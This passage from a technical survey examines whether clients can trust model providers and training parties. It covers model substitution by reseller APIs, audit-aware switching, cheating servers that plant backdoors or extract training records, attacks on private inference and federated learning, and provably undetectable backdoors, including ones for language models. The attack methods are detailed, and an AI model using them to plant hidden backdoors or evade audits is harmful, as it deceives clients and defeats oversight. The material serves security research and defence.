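The argument from reputation predicts worse conduct from providers that nobody can identify. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined such providers, known as "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the makers don't sell it. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers reported their results.

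The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model.

This finding is more serious than Gao and colleagues' 11 out of 31. A quantised copy of the right model can fail their test, but it should usually still resemble the original more than any other model. Failing a fingerprint test therefore suggests that a different model may be answering.

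Only six of the 11 mismatches, however, pointed to a model that is cheaper to run. For example, two services' "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4, a small open model, and two services' version of DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like the one that answers without reasoning. Four others pointed to a larger or newer model from the same maker, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has no obvious financial motive to make that substitution, so these may be errors by the fingerprinting tool or mistakes in how the service directs requests. The remaining mismatch was between two versions of the same DeepSeek model.

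Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on six services of their own, three honest and three that swapped models. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the swaps. At these error rates, 11 false alarms in 24 would be extremely unlikely, although real services may be harder to classify than the test services.

A model could also pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, but the versions on all three shadow services scored about 37%, even though the tool identified each as Gemini-2.5-flash. The three services matched Google's answers almost equally often, on 49.57% to 49.65% of the questions. The researchers could not establish the cause. The services might share a supplier or a software fault, since 11 of the 17 use the same open-source reselling software or closely related software.

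### Error, cost-cutting and intent

Under the honest-but-curious definition, a provider violates the protocol if it loads the wrong weights, whether by accident or to save money. The reasons for assuming that providers follow the protocol, however, are mostly about their intentions. A good reputation and the threat of a lawsuit discourage deliberate cheating, but they are less effective against mistakes that the provider doesn't know about. It therefore matters why real services run models other than the ones they name.

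There are many innocent explanations. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists changes a provider may make to a model besides quantising it, including training it further, adding safety filters, rewriting prompts, changing default settings and sending some requests to a related model. (Some of its authors declare a possible conflict of interest because they work for a company that sells a service for choosing between providers.) Gao and colleagues add that a provider may have implemented a setting incorrectly.

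The original can also change. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by asking questions at the limits of their knowledge and repeats the test over several months. After nine weeks, one of the 11 reference endpoints, which ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, had drifted. The share of its answers that differed from its earlier ones had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%. With 11 endpoints, a result this strong would occur by chance about one time in five, but the model's official API showed the same shift. An auditor who compared another provider's answers with the old ones could have wrongly blamed that provider for the change.

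*Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers. In its tests, one provider's Kimi K2.5, which normally reasons before answering, gave answers that matched its predecessor, Kimi K2. It produced a median of three tokens and no reasoning. But when reasoning was turned off at other providers, the K2.5 endpoints that still gave one-word answers also matched K2. The first provider may therefore have run K2.5 with reasoning turned off, or it may have sold K2 under the newer name. The test can't distinguish between these cases because the answers are the same.

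In another case, an endpoint named after Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched a different laboratory's model, which is much harder to explain as a setting. In a third, a supposed DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint identified itself as DeepSeek and billed for token counts consistent with the real model, but its answers suggested different weights. The paper leaves that case unresolved.

Cost-cutting is easier to recognise than intent to deceive, because a provider may cut costs openly. *Token Arena* (2026), a continuing comparison of hosted models, doesn't penalise a provider for selling a quantised model under a name such as "FP8" or "Turbo", but does if the provider keeps the original name, returns materially different answers and doesn't disclose the change on its price page.

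By this standard, even replacing the model can be honest. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), reports that Anthropic passes some sensitive requests for its Fable 5 model to the less capable Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The article adds that American rules against deceptive business practices may apply if a company hides such a change deep in its documentation. It also reports that legal experts usually class hosted models as services, so ordinary product warranties are hard to apply and much depends on the wording of the contract. The bank would therefore benefit from a contract that specifies the model, its version and its precision.

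Proving intent would take evidence about the provider as well as its answers. Zhang and colleagues call some of the shadow services' claims deceptive because the advertised model name conflicts with the fingerprint, but they say this doesn't establish what the operators intended. An operator may have bought access from a supplier who switched the model.

The clearest sign of intent would be a provider that behaves well only during audits. *Ventor-QTest* describes this as one of five kinds of misconduct, and 科技行者 calls it the hardest to deal with. The provider uses a classifier to guess which requests are tests, answers those with the real model, and sends the rest to a cheaper one. If the auditor always asks the same public questions, the provider can use a list of them instead of a classifier. Secret questions stay useful longer, but they may leak or become recognisable with use. According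 to *Ventor-QTest*, no test based on answers alone, including its own, fully solves this problem.

Auditors can make their requests look more like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that uses natural questions and needs only one answer to each, whereas Gao and colleagues' test repeats every prompt. A provider can respond by cheating less often. When *API-TAIL* compared adapted versions of both tests, neither detected a provider that replaced one answer in ten, given 200 requests. *API-TAIL*'s own test did much better overall, but at this rate, with typical user settings, it never detected one of the substitutes, the previous release of the same model running on the developer's own platform.

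Some large customers acknowledge that they can't check what providers run. The French government runs a website on which people compare answers from different language models. According to *compar:IA* (2026), its operators cannot verify whether a proprietary model's answer comes from the language model alone or whether the provider also processes the text, calls on other tools or sends the request elsewhere. They ask for full-precision or high-quality quantised versions of open models, but some hosting companies may use lower precision without saying so.

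## What can a party gain by departing slightly from the protocol?

A company's reputation restrains it only if someone would notice cheating. Jagielski and colleagues played the part of a cheating server in private training. In several of their attacks, the server got what it wanted and the model stayed almost as accurate as before. These attacks are counterexamples to the common argument that tampering would spoil the model and the client would see its poor accuracy on test data.

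In one scenario, outside clients split their data among several servers that train a model together, and one server cheats. During training, this server never sees the records or the weights, and it can't alter the records themselves. It can interfere only by introducing additive errors into the computation.

### Steering a calculation without seeing it

Most of the experiments used logistic regression, the simple classifier in the loan example, which outputs a probability, P. Its gradient is each of the applicant's details multiplied by F, where F = P − y and y is the true answer (1 if the applicant repaid, 0 if not). The earlier applicant, who repaid, had details of 3.5, 4 and 2 and a P of 0.7, so F was −0.3 and the gradient was −1.05, −1.2 and −0.6.

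The cheating server can shift the gradient because each entry is the result of a multiplication. If it adds 0.5 to the second entry, −1.2 becomes −0.7. The server doesn't know either number, but it knows how much it has changed the weight for income and in which direction.

The server can also scale the gradient by changing F, which is a factor in every entry. In many systems the last step in computing P is a multiplication, so the server can add 100 to P. F becomes 99.7, and the gradient becomes 348.95, 398.8 and 199.4. If the applicant had defaulted, F would have gone from 0.7 to 100.7, which changes the weights in the same direction by almost the same amount. The server can therefore make one record dominate a training step, but it can't choose whether this strengthens or reverses the record's normal effect, because that depends on the secret y.

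With a neural network, the server can reduce most of the gradient to zero by subtracting a large number from every total before the ReLU step. Every ReLU then outputs 0, and the network learns almost nothing from that record. Jagielski and colleagues found no way to do this in logistic regression, where the server would have to make P equal to y.

Adding a large constant also helps a server that can only flip the results of comparisons. Some systems approximate the probability curve with three straight lines and use comparisons to pick the right one. A flip achieves little unless the server knows which line applies, so the server can first add a large number to the total to ensure that it lies on the last line. Flipping a comparison then produces a value far outside the normal range of 0 to 1.

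### Backdoors that leave accuracy almost unchanged

Jagielski and colleagues attacked logistic regression and two-layer neural networks, using four standard datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), Texas (hospital records), Purchase (shopping histories) and US census data. For the last three, they used 20,000 records for training, gave the attacker another 20,000 and kept 20,000 for testing. They simulated the protocols with a program that does the same calculations without the cryptography, includes the approximations that real protocols use, and inserts errors where a cheating server could.

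To plant a backdoor in a logistic regression model, the server trains its own model on similar data. It computes the gradient that would plant the backdoor in this model, then adds that gradient to the secret one. This works because the same gradient tends to have a similar effect on two logistic regression models trained on similar data.

The backdoor was meant to make the model put inputs from one class into another whenever the first feature was set to 1. In the bank's case, this would be like approving anyone who enters a certain value in the first box of the form. It worked on 99.96% to 100% of test inputs across the three datasets. A similar attack, meant to make the model misclassify five chosen test examples, succeeded every time. Each figure is an average over ten runs, and the average drop in accuracy was never more than 2.3 percentage points.

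A client would struggle to notice such a loss in accuracy. Two honest training runs can differ slightly in accuracy, and the client has no untampered model to compare with its own. Even the honest models reached only about 60% accuracy on Texas and 70% on Purchase.

Neural networks were harder to attack because two equally good networks can have completely different weights, so a gradient computed on one is of little use on the other. The server instead overrode one neuron to respond mainly to the backdoor's trigger, and linked that neuron to the answer the server wanted. The backdoor again worked nearly every time, and accuracy fell by at most 4 points.

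A server can also help a data owner who supplies false records. In logistic regression on the Texas data, a few mislabelled records alone changed only 8% of the targeted predictions. When the server scaled up the gradients of those records, all of the targeted predictions changed and accuracy stayed at about 60%. With a neural network on the Purchase data, the same scaling raised the share of targeted predictions changed from 36% to 90%, but accuracy fell from 54% to 41%, a drop that a client might well question.

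### Getting private records out of the training

The other attacks exposed training data to a server that also sees the finished model. Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training set, works best on unusual or mislabelled records because the model has to learn them individually. The server makes the model learn an ordinary record as if it were mislabelled by scaling the record's gradient towards an arbitrary answer.

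The table gives the share of training records that the attacker correctly identified, at a setting that wrongly flags one in 1,000 records from outside the training set.

| Data | Model | Without tampering | With tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Logistic regression | 3.0% | 76.0% |
| Texas | Neural network | 0.8% | 46.6% |
| Purchase | Logistic regression | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Purchase | Neural network | 0.4% | 6.0% |
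| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.18% | 4.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Neural network | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The improvement was large on the Texas data and much smaller in absolute terms on the other datasets. Accuracy fell by no more than 2 points on Fashion-MNIST, but by 8 on average for the neural network on Purchase. An attacker can lose less accuracy by scaling less, but it then identifies fewer records. It also can't choose whose record to expose unless it knows the order in which the servers process them.

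With much stronger scaling, the server can recover a whole record. The gradient for a single record is a multiple of that record. Scaling this gradient by 10,000 in the last training step makes it far larger than the weights learned so far, so the final weights are essentially a copy of the record. On Fashion-MNIST, the recovered pictures looked almost identical to the originals, with an average error per pixel of 1.7% of the full range for logistic regression and 3.6% for the neural network.

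This attack also reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten types of clothing. The paper's abstract mentions exact reconstruction soon after claiming "essentially *zero* risk" of detection, but the paper's summary of the attacks lists reconstruction as not stealthy. A server might still do it if it valued the data more than its reputation. The client would know that the training had failed, but couldn't tell from the servers' pieces which server had caused the failure, or whether the cause was a software fault.

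The researchers also classified an attack on fairness as not stealthy. Five simulated parties each contributed 1,000 census records from a different US state, and the server tried to make the model worse for California. Scaling the gradients of the Californian records reduced a neural network's accuracy by 7.2 points for California and 2.7 points for the other states. For this attack, the server had to know which records came from California.

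### What the small models leave open

Jagielski and colleagues used small models because private training is so slow that most research in the field does the same. They expect the attacks to work on larger models. This is plausible for scaling, which relies on the way gradients are calculated in every network. It is less certain for backdoors, since the method for linear models failed on two-layer networks, and a deep network might need yet another method.

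"Stealthy" in this study means only that the model remains accurate. A client that searched the finished model for backdoors might find one, although it would need some idea of what to look for. But real protocols round their numbers and have to truncate them after each multiplication, which might give a cheating server ways to attack that the simulation left out.

The attacks also differ in how easy they would be to block. Scaling attacks depend on tampering with the step that produces the probabilities, so protecting that step, which took less than 1% of the computing time in one system, would stop them. Shifting attacks can alter any of the multiplications that produce the gradient. The attacks on Fashion-MNIST altered about 1.5 million of these, so randomly checking two in every 100,000 multiplications would miss the tampering less than once in a trillion runs. However, Jagielski and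 colleagues don't know how to build such a check without making it slow or predictable, and they think an attacker could succeed by altering far fewer multiplications.

### Clients that take the model

In private inference, the client can cheat as well. Lehmkuhl and colleagues attacked protocols in which the client and server evaluate the neural network together, each holding a piece of every intermediate result. *SecureML* and Delphi both work this way.

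A cheating client can effectively remove a ReLU. Suppose a neuron's total is −5. ReLU should turn it into 0, which protects the server's weights because any negative total gives 0. The client instead adds 100 to its piece of the total before the ReLU step, making the total 95, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The client then subtracts 100 from its piece of the output, so the two pieces add up to −5 again.

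A network without ReLUs or similar functions only multiplies and adds, so a client can work out its weights by solving linear equations. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that an attack using this method needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's answers. It also recovered the weights exactly, while the earlier attack only approximated them. The number of queries depends on how many weights the network has rather than how many layers it has, so the attack worked on networks 100 times deeper than the earlier one could handle.

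The security proofs of these protocols correctly show that a client learns nothing extra if it passes on the piece it received, but the protocols don't check that it does. The server can't tell whether the client has changed the piece, because it looks random either way. *Muse* adds a check that the client has passed on the piece unchanged.

Making a check of this kind faster can create new weaknesses. Fang and colleagues examined SIMC, a more efficient successor to *Muse*. SIMC uses garbled circuits, which are encrypted logic circuits that one party prepares and the other runs without seeing the values inside. If the server reuses a circuit to save work, the client may learn the inputs and outputs of each ReLU step. It can then estimate the weights by linear regression. In a test on one layer of a seven-layer network, the mean squared error of the recovered weights was below 0.0001. SIMC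 has this weakness only if the server reuses circuits.

### Clients that get the answer they want

A client may care more about a particular decision than about the weights. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) gives the example of a face-recognition system that hides users' pictures from the server. An intruder who wants the system to recognise an administrator submits a picture, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the system's scores move in the right direction. After enough rounds, the system gives the wrong answer, even though the picture still looks much the same to a person.

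Similar attacks already existed for unencrypted models. Xue and colleagues improved the order and size of the changes for networks designed to run under encryption. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 94% of pictures, with an average of about 200 queries each. Two earlier attacks succeeded on 72% and 74% with about 300, the most that the experiment allowed. On medical images of the eye, the new attack succeeded on 76%, against 51% and 64%, with about the same number of queries. Xue and colleagues claim that their attack needs three to eight times fewer queries than earlier ones, a much larger saving than these averages show.

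Xue and colleagues call this client malicious, but it follows the protocol exactly. It encrypts an input, receives the scores and decides what to send next. The honest-but-curious definition allows a client to submit a misleading picture. A protocol that is secure against malicious parties wouldn't stop the attack either, because the client could do the same even if a trusted third party ran the model and returned the scores. Encryption does help the client, because the server can't see that it is receiving hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

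### Servers that steal and still answer correctly

A client usually defends against a cheating server by checking some of the answers, but this may not protect the client's data. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a server could read a client's hidden values in several well-known private inference systems, including Delphi, and still return the right result.

In Delphi, the server prepares the garbled circuit for each ReLU step. The circuit should subtract a random mask that only the client knows, so that the server sees a meaningless number. A cheating server can prepare the circuit so that the mask has no effect. The client runs it and can't see the difference, because the contents are encrypted. The server then learns the real intermediate values and can finish the calculation itself. It adjusts its piece of the final result so that the client still receives the correct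 answer.

Other systems use oblivious transfer for these steps, often with the server as the receiver. A cheating receiver can obtain both of the sender's secrets without the sender noticing, as in the protocol proved secure earlier.

Chen and colleagues argue from the structure of the protocols and don't report testing either attack. If they are right, the theft also works against systems such as *Fusion*, whose test samples can detect only a server that gives wrong answers.

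### Stealing a model from its owner's own server

Many companies that own models rent computers to run them, which adds a third party. Suppose the loan company doesn't trust the cloud provider with its weights, and the bank doesn't trust either of them with its applicants' data. With multi-key encryption, the company encrypts the weights and the bank encrypts the application, each under its own key. The cloud server combines them into an encrypted decision that nobody can read without both keys. The company partially decrypts the decision, and the bank completes the decryption.

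This arrangement is secure if the cloud server is honest-but-curious, even if it pools its view with the bank's. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, point out that it fails completely if the server departs from the protocol and colludes with the bank. The server already has the encrypted weights, so it can return those in place of the decision. The company does its part of the decryption as usual, and the bank ends up with readable weights. If the weights don't all fit into one reply, the bank and the server can repeat this until they have the whole model. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack.

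The company can't detect the attack, because an encrypted weight looks like an encrypted decision. It could ask to see each result before releasing it, but it would then learn the bank's decisions, which the system was supposed to hide. Kanpak and colleagues excluded cheating servers from their system because of a similar danger. The attack requires only one wrong message and no extra computation, so it should work on a model of any size that such a system can run. *SONNI* adds a hidden test calculation to detect the attack.

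### Federated servers that alter the model

In federated learning, the server is supposed to send out the true combined model at the start of each round. A server that follows the protocol can sometimes recover records from a client's update, but this gets harder as the client trains on more records at once, because their contributions blend together. A server can make the contributions easier to separate by changing the weights it sends out.

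*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a server can gain by departing slightly from the protocol. As with the loan applicant earlier, the server can recover a record exactly if it is the only record that makes a particular ReLU neuron's total positive. This sometimes happens by chance in an unaltered model. Boenisch and colleagues altered the weights, mostly by rescaling some of them, to make it happen much more often.

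The attack used updates based on 100 records at a time to recover, without error, more than half of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also recovered more than 65% of the texts in a set of film reviews. It needs a small sample of similar data to prepare the weights, but almost no computing power afterwards.

The server can do this without spoiling the shared model. It can send altered weights to a few clients in a few rounds and use everyone else's updates to train a good model. In the ten banks' project, nine banks could receive the real model while the server read the tenth bank's loan records. Secure aggregation doesn't necessarily prevent this. Boenisch and colleagues cite an attack in which the server gets around it by sending different models to different clients.

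More recent attacks need less information or handle more data. *ARES* (2026) presents an attack that works on realistically large batches of records without changing the network's layout. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes one in which the server needs no sample data, only the range of values each input can take. It assumes that clients trust the server and use its weights without checking them. Another attack, Geminio, lets the server describe in ordinary words what to recover, such as "human faces".

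Clients in federated learning receive the model in readable form, so they can inspect it. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that malicious servers extract much more than passive ones, but that inspecting the model may expose their attacks. The earliest attacks added layers to the network, which any client that knew the agreed layout could spot. Later attackers changed only the weights and often described the changes as hard to see.

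Carletti, Foggia and colleagues tested four of these later attacks, including Geminio, in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). In the two designed by hand, many neurons had nearly identical or proportional weights, which is very unlikely after normal training. The other two lacked this pattern because the attacker had used an optimisation program to find the weights, but the altered model suddenly performed much worse on the client's own data than the client's copy from an earlier round.

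Checks for these signs caught every attack in all 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of clients. In 19 of them, the checks raised a false alarm in fewer than 1% of honest rounds. The two highest false-alarm rates were 34% and 24%. More lenient settings lowered both to about 4%, and the checks still caught nearly every attack. A client can run the checks before it sends an update, so a warning comes in time to protect the data.

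Carletti and colleagues designed the checks after studying these four attacks, and none of the attackers had tried to evade them. A server that knew about the checks would have to find weights that separate the client's records and also perform normally on them. This is harder, but the server can work on it in private and needs to succeed in only one round.

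## Can the client tell whether the developer trained the model honestly?

The bank can test the finished classifier on records it held back. Suppose it tries 10,000 past loans and the classifier gets 90% right, as promised. Chance would rarely shift the measured accuracy by more than about 0.6 percentage points, so the company can hardly lie about the average. But the test could easily miss rare failures. If the classifier misbehaves on one application in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that the test includes such a case, and even then the bank would see just one more mistake among about a thousand.

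Past records also don't include applications that someone will later alter on purpose. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the company sells a "profile-cleaning" service on the side, telling paying customers how to change the last digits of the loan amount they request so that the classifier approves them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a fraud filter with 90% accuracy. The supplier could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass, or sell tiny changes, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street".

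The bank could also probe the classifier with unusual applications or examine its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, neither would help the bank tell whether the developer trained the model honestly.

### What "undetectable" means

Their definition starts with an honest training method, Train, which turns data into a classifier h. For each application x, h(x) is 1 (approve) or −1 (reject). A backdoor consists of two more programs. Backdoor also trains a classifier, h̃, but it produces a secret key as well. Activate uses the key to turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, for which the decision is reversed:

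h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if h̃ and h are computationally indistinguishable, like the real and simulated views in a security proof. h̃ must therefore be about as accurate as h, since otherwise a simple accuracy test would distinguish them.

The definition has two main versions, which differ in what the bank may examine. Under black-box undetectability, the bank can submit as many applications as it has time for but sees only the answers. Under white-box undetectability, the bank also has the complete classifier, including every weight, and still can't tell whether the developer trained it honestly.

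### A backdoor that only a signature opens

The black-box result covers every kind of classifier. It uses digital signatures. The owner of the private key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The company trains a model h honestly, then adds a signature check that contains the public key. The resulting model is h̃. The check treats most of an application as a message and some other inconspicuous digits as a possible signature. One inconspicuous digit in the message specifies the answer the customer wants. If the signature is valid, h̃ gives that answer. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as h.

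The classifiers h and h̃ disagree only on applications that contain a valid signature, so an efficient tester who found such an application without the private key would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding a disagreement, and every answer the bank receives is the one the honest classifier would have given. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

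The signature also protects the company's illegal business, because a customer who buys one altered application can't use it to create another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

A bank that reads the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction isn't designed to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check can be implemented as a four-layer neural network, so it needn't make a large network deeper. A bank that finds the check would have good reason to reject the classifier, but it couldn't produce an application that triggers the check, so it would have no example of a wrong decision to show in court.

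Extra training may not remove the backdoor. None of the applications that the bank can produce has a valid signature, so the signature check typically has no effect on the errors that training tries to correct, and its weights don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network completely resistant to this kind of training. The developer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same, every gradient is zero, and training changes nothing. (A bank that tried to train such a network would at least notice that it never improved.)

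The signature has to fit into parts of the input that nobody looks at closely. Common types of signature take up 512 bits. A photograph or a long document has plenty of room for that, but a form with a name, an age, an address and two amounts has little.

### Tampering only with the random coins

For white-box undetectability, the company must leave no visible machinery. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. It uses a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit draws a random list of weights g from a normal distribution and a random offset b between 0 and 1, and these never change. Training adjusts only the output weights w. The decision is the sign of

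w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(⟨g₂, x⟩ + b₂)) + …

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the same kind of sum of products as in CKKS encryption.

The dishonest company follows this method on the bank's own data, changing only how it draws the g's. It first chooses a secret list of numbers, s, as its key, then draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5 or −0.5. To reverse a decision, it adds s to the application.

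For example, suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 for one unit. The cosine of a tenth of a full turn is 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 2.5, adding s to x raises the total to 2.6. The two whole turns make no difference, but the extra half turn changes the cosine to −0.81. The cosine changes sign in all the other units too, so the whole sum changes sign and the decision flips, whatever output weights the training has found.

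Anyone who knows s can confirm the backdoor by computing ⟨g, s⟩ for each unit. To anyone else, the g's look like ordinary random draws. In two dimensions, a plot of them would show stripes. In thousands of dimensions, the stripes appear only along the direction of s, and no efficient method for finding that direction is known. Distinguishing such g's from truly random draws is called the continuous learning with errors problem. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved that it is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of lattice problem for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

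If the company hands over the training data and all its random values, the bank could repeat the training and get exactly the same classifier, but it still wouldn't find the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a preliminary version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Here the random weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few inputs. Adding the key to an application raises the neurons' totals, which changes the output.

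| Model | What the bank may examine | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers only | Reversing a one-way function |
| Random Fourier features | Weights, training data and coins | Lattice problems, in their hardest cases |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons (preliminary) | Weights, training data and coins | Finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network of points, in typical cases |

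The random-feature backdoors have a practical weakness compared with the signature backdoor. Activating one always means adding the same key, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any application.

These results also limit robustness certification. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool, and an efficient program could always confirm this. The program would approve h and reject h̃, thereby telling them apart, so it cannot exist where there is an undetectable backdoor.

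### When is it cheating to choose one's own coins?

Lindell's warning that a party may break a protocol completely by choosing its coins non-randomly applies well to this company. But Aumann and Lindell (2010) write in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* that a party has not cheated if it uses pseudorandom coins where the protocol prescribes random ones. A program makes pseudorandom coins by stretching a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Nearly all software gets its random numbers this way. This exception is a problem here because the company's tampered weights also pass every efficient test.

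The two remarks are compatible because Aumann and Lindell define cheating by what it achieves. A party cheats if it achieves something that would be impossible with a trusted person doing the computation. By that standard, how the coins look matters less than what the party knows about them and can do with that knowledge.

A company that uses an ordinary generator knows the seed, but the seed doesn't help it change loan decisions, and nobody could have noticed a difference in the outcome if it had used truly random coins. In oblivious transfer, a receiver that picks x₀ and uses F(x₀) as its coins has coins that are random by any test, even one with unlimited computing power. But it also knows x₀, which an honest receiver wouldn't, and this lets it read the second bit. Similarly, the company with the backdoor has weights that look random, but it also holds s. A client that tests the coins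 for randomness therefore can't tell whether the company knows something that lets it cheat.

Whether the company has cheated also depends on what the trusted person would do. If the trusted person draws the coins, trains the classifier and gives it to the bank, the company never obtains a key. Planting a backdoor then achieves something impossible in the ideal arrangement, so it counts as cheating. But if the protocol lets the company supply the starting weights as its own input, the company could give the trusted person tampered weights too, so even a protocol that is secure against malicious parties would allow the backdoor. The bank needs a protocol in which the company doesn't choose the coins alone, and a proof that the company ran the right program must also cover where the coins came from.

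Sometimes a party's random values are compromised without its knowledge. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a US government standard, could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. Someone using the generator in good faith would have followed the rules, but the holder of the secret could have known the "random" values in advance.

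### How far the theorems reach

The white-box proofs cover networks whose first layer keeps the random weights the developer started with. Ordinary training changes such weights many times, which may destroy a backdoor hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes another weakness, which it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. In the random Fourier feature construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the company's, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives the company no special power.

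Their own construction does, and it works in networks of any depth. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress its input into fewer numbers. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph. The key is a list of whole numbers, z, for which the first layer's output is close to zero. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x, however different the two look. Someone could use this to pass one input off as another that the system accepts. In a small experiment with pictures of ankle boots, the network's internal description of an altered boot was much closer to that of the original than to that of another ordinary boot.

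Unlimited computing power helps a detector little against this backdoor. The detector could find z by trying every possibility, but that wouldn't be evidence of tampering, because the first layer compresses its input so much that an honest network also has changes like z. The only difference is that nobody knows the honest network's changes.

The guarantee is limited because the distributions of tampered and honest networks differ by up to roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 200, this is about 0.14, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that is right 57% of the time. By contrast, the company's advantage over an outsider grows exponentially with n/m. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an honest developer could also use z to prove that it trained the model, since nobody else could have found z.

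This theorem doesn't cover most large models, because their first layer is trained along with the rest. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box backdoors to some language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it does its job. But Bogdanov and colleagues object that this method is far too slow for practical use. It also requires even honest developers to put scrambled programs into their models, which a client might find suspicious in itself.

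Two papers from May 2026 deal with more realistic image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues) proves that backdoors in pretrained classifiers can be undetectable, under the same kind of assumption as the ReLU result, and tests this extensively. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* relies more on experiments, in which the backdoor survived several defences that a client might apply after training.

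The signature theorem applies to the largest models if the client can only send questions and read answers, as with most commercial language models. For large models with public weights, nobody has a practical backdoor that is provably undetectable, but a backdoor can escape notice without a proof. A bank can limit which backdoors are possible, because the definition of undetectability compares h̃ with an agreed training method. If the bank specifies ordinary training for every layer, it rules out the constructions that need a fixed random layer. If it lacks the expertise to choose and leaves the choice to the company, the company can pick a method that suits a backdoor.

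### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose treating every model as if it had a backdoor, even when the client doesn't know whether it has one. Their method comes from a 1980s idea for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 30. The program computes 7 + 30 = 37 and 5 − 30 = 75 (mod 100), then adds the results to get 112, which wraps round to 12. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ is 0.61. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be right, without ever finding out which inputs the program gets wrong.

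The same trick can protect a loan applicant if the true repayment scores roughly follow a linear formula. The bank makes up random applicants whose details can be combined to give the real applicant's, has the classifier score them instead, and combines the scores in the same way. Each made-up applicant has to look typical on its own, because the classifier is accurate on nearly all typical applicants. The company can't prepare for these applicants because it doesn't know which ones the bank will choose.

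Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works when the true relationship is close to a linear or polynomial formula. For simple yes-or-no rules, such as those that depend on only a few inputs, another method cleans the whole model at once. The bank can use these methods without access to the weights. The proofs assume that repayment follows a simple pattern, but they assume nothing about the company's honesty that the bank can't check. They guarantee that the cleaned model is accurate on average and gives essentially the same answers whether or not the company planted a backdoor, but not that it gives the right answer for each applicant.

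In an older defence, randomised smoothing, the bank also asks the model several questions, but all about slight variations of the same application. It averages the answers so that a tiny change can't flip the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of this in 2022 and found that it works if the bank knows how large the company's alterations can be. But a company that knows how much the bank smooths can design a backdoor that needs larger alterations. Smoothing is also useless against a secret list, because the company can corrupt the answers for every application similar to that of a person on the list.

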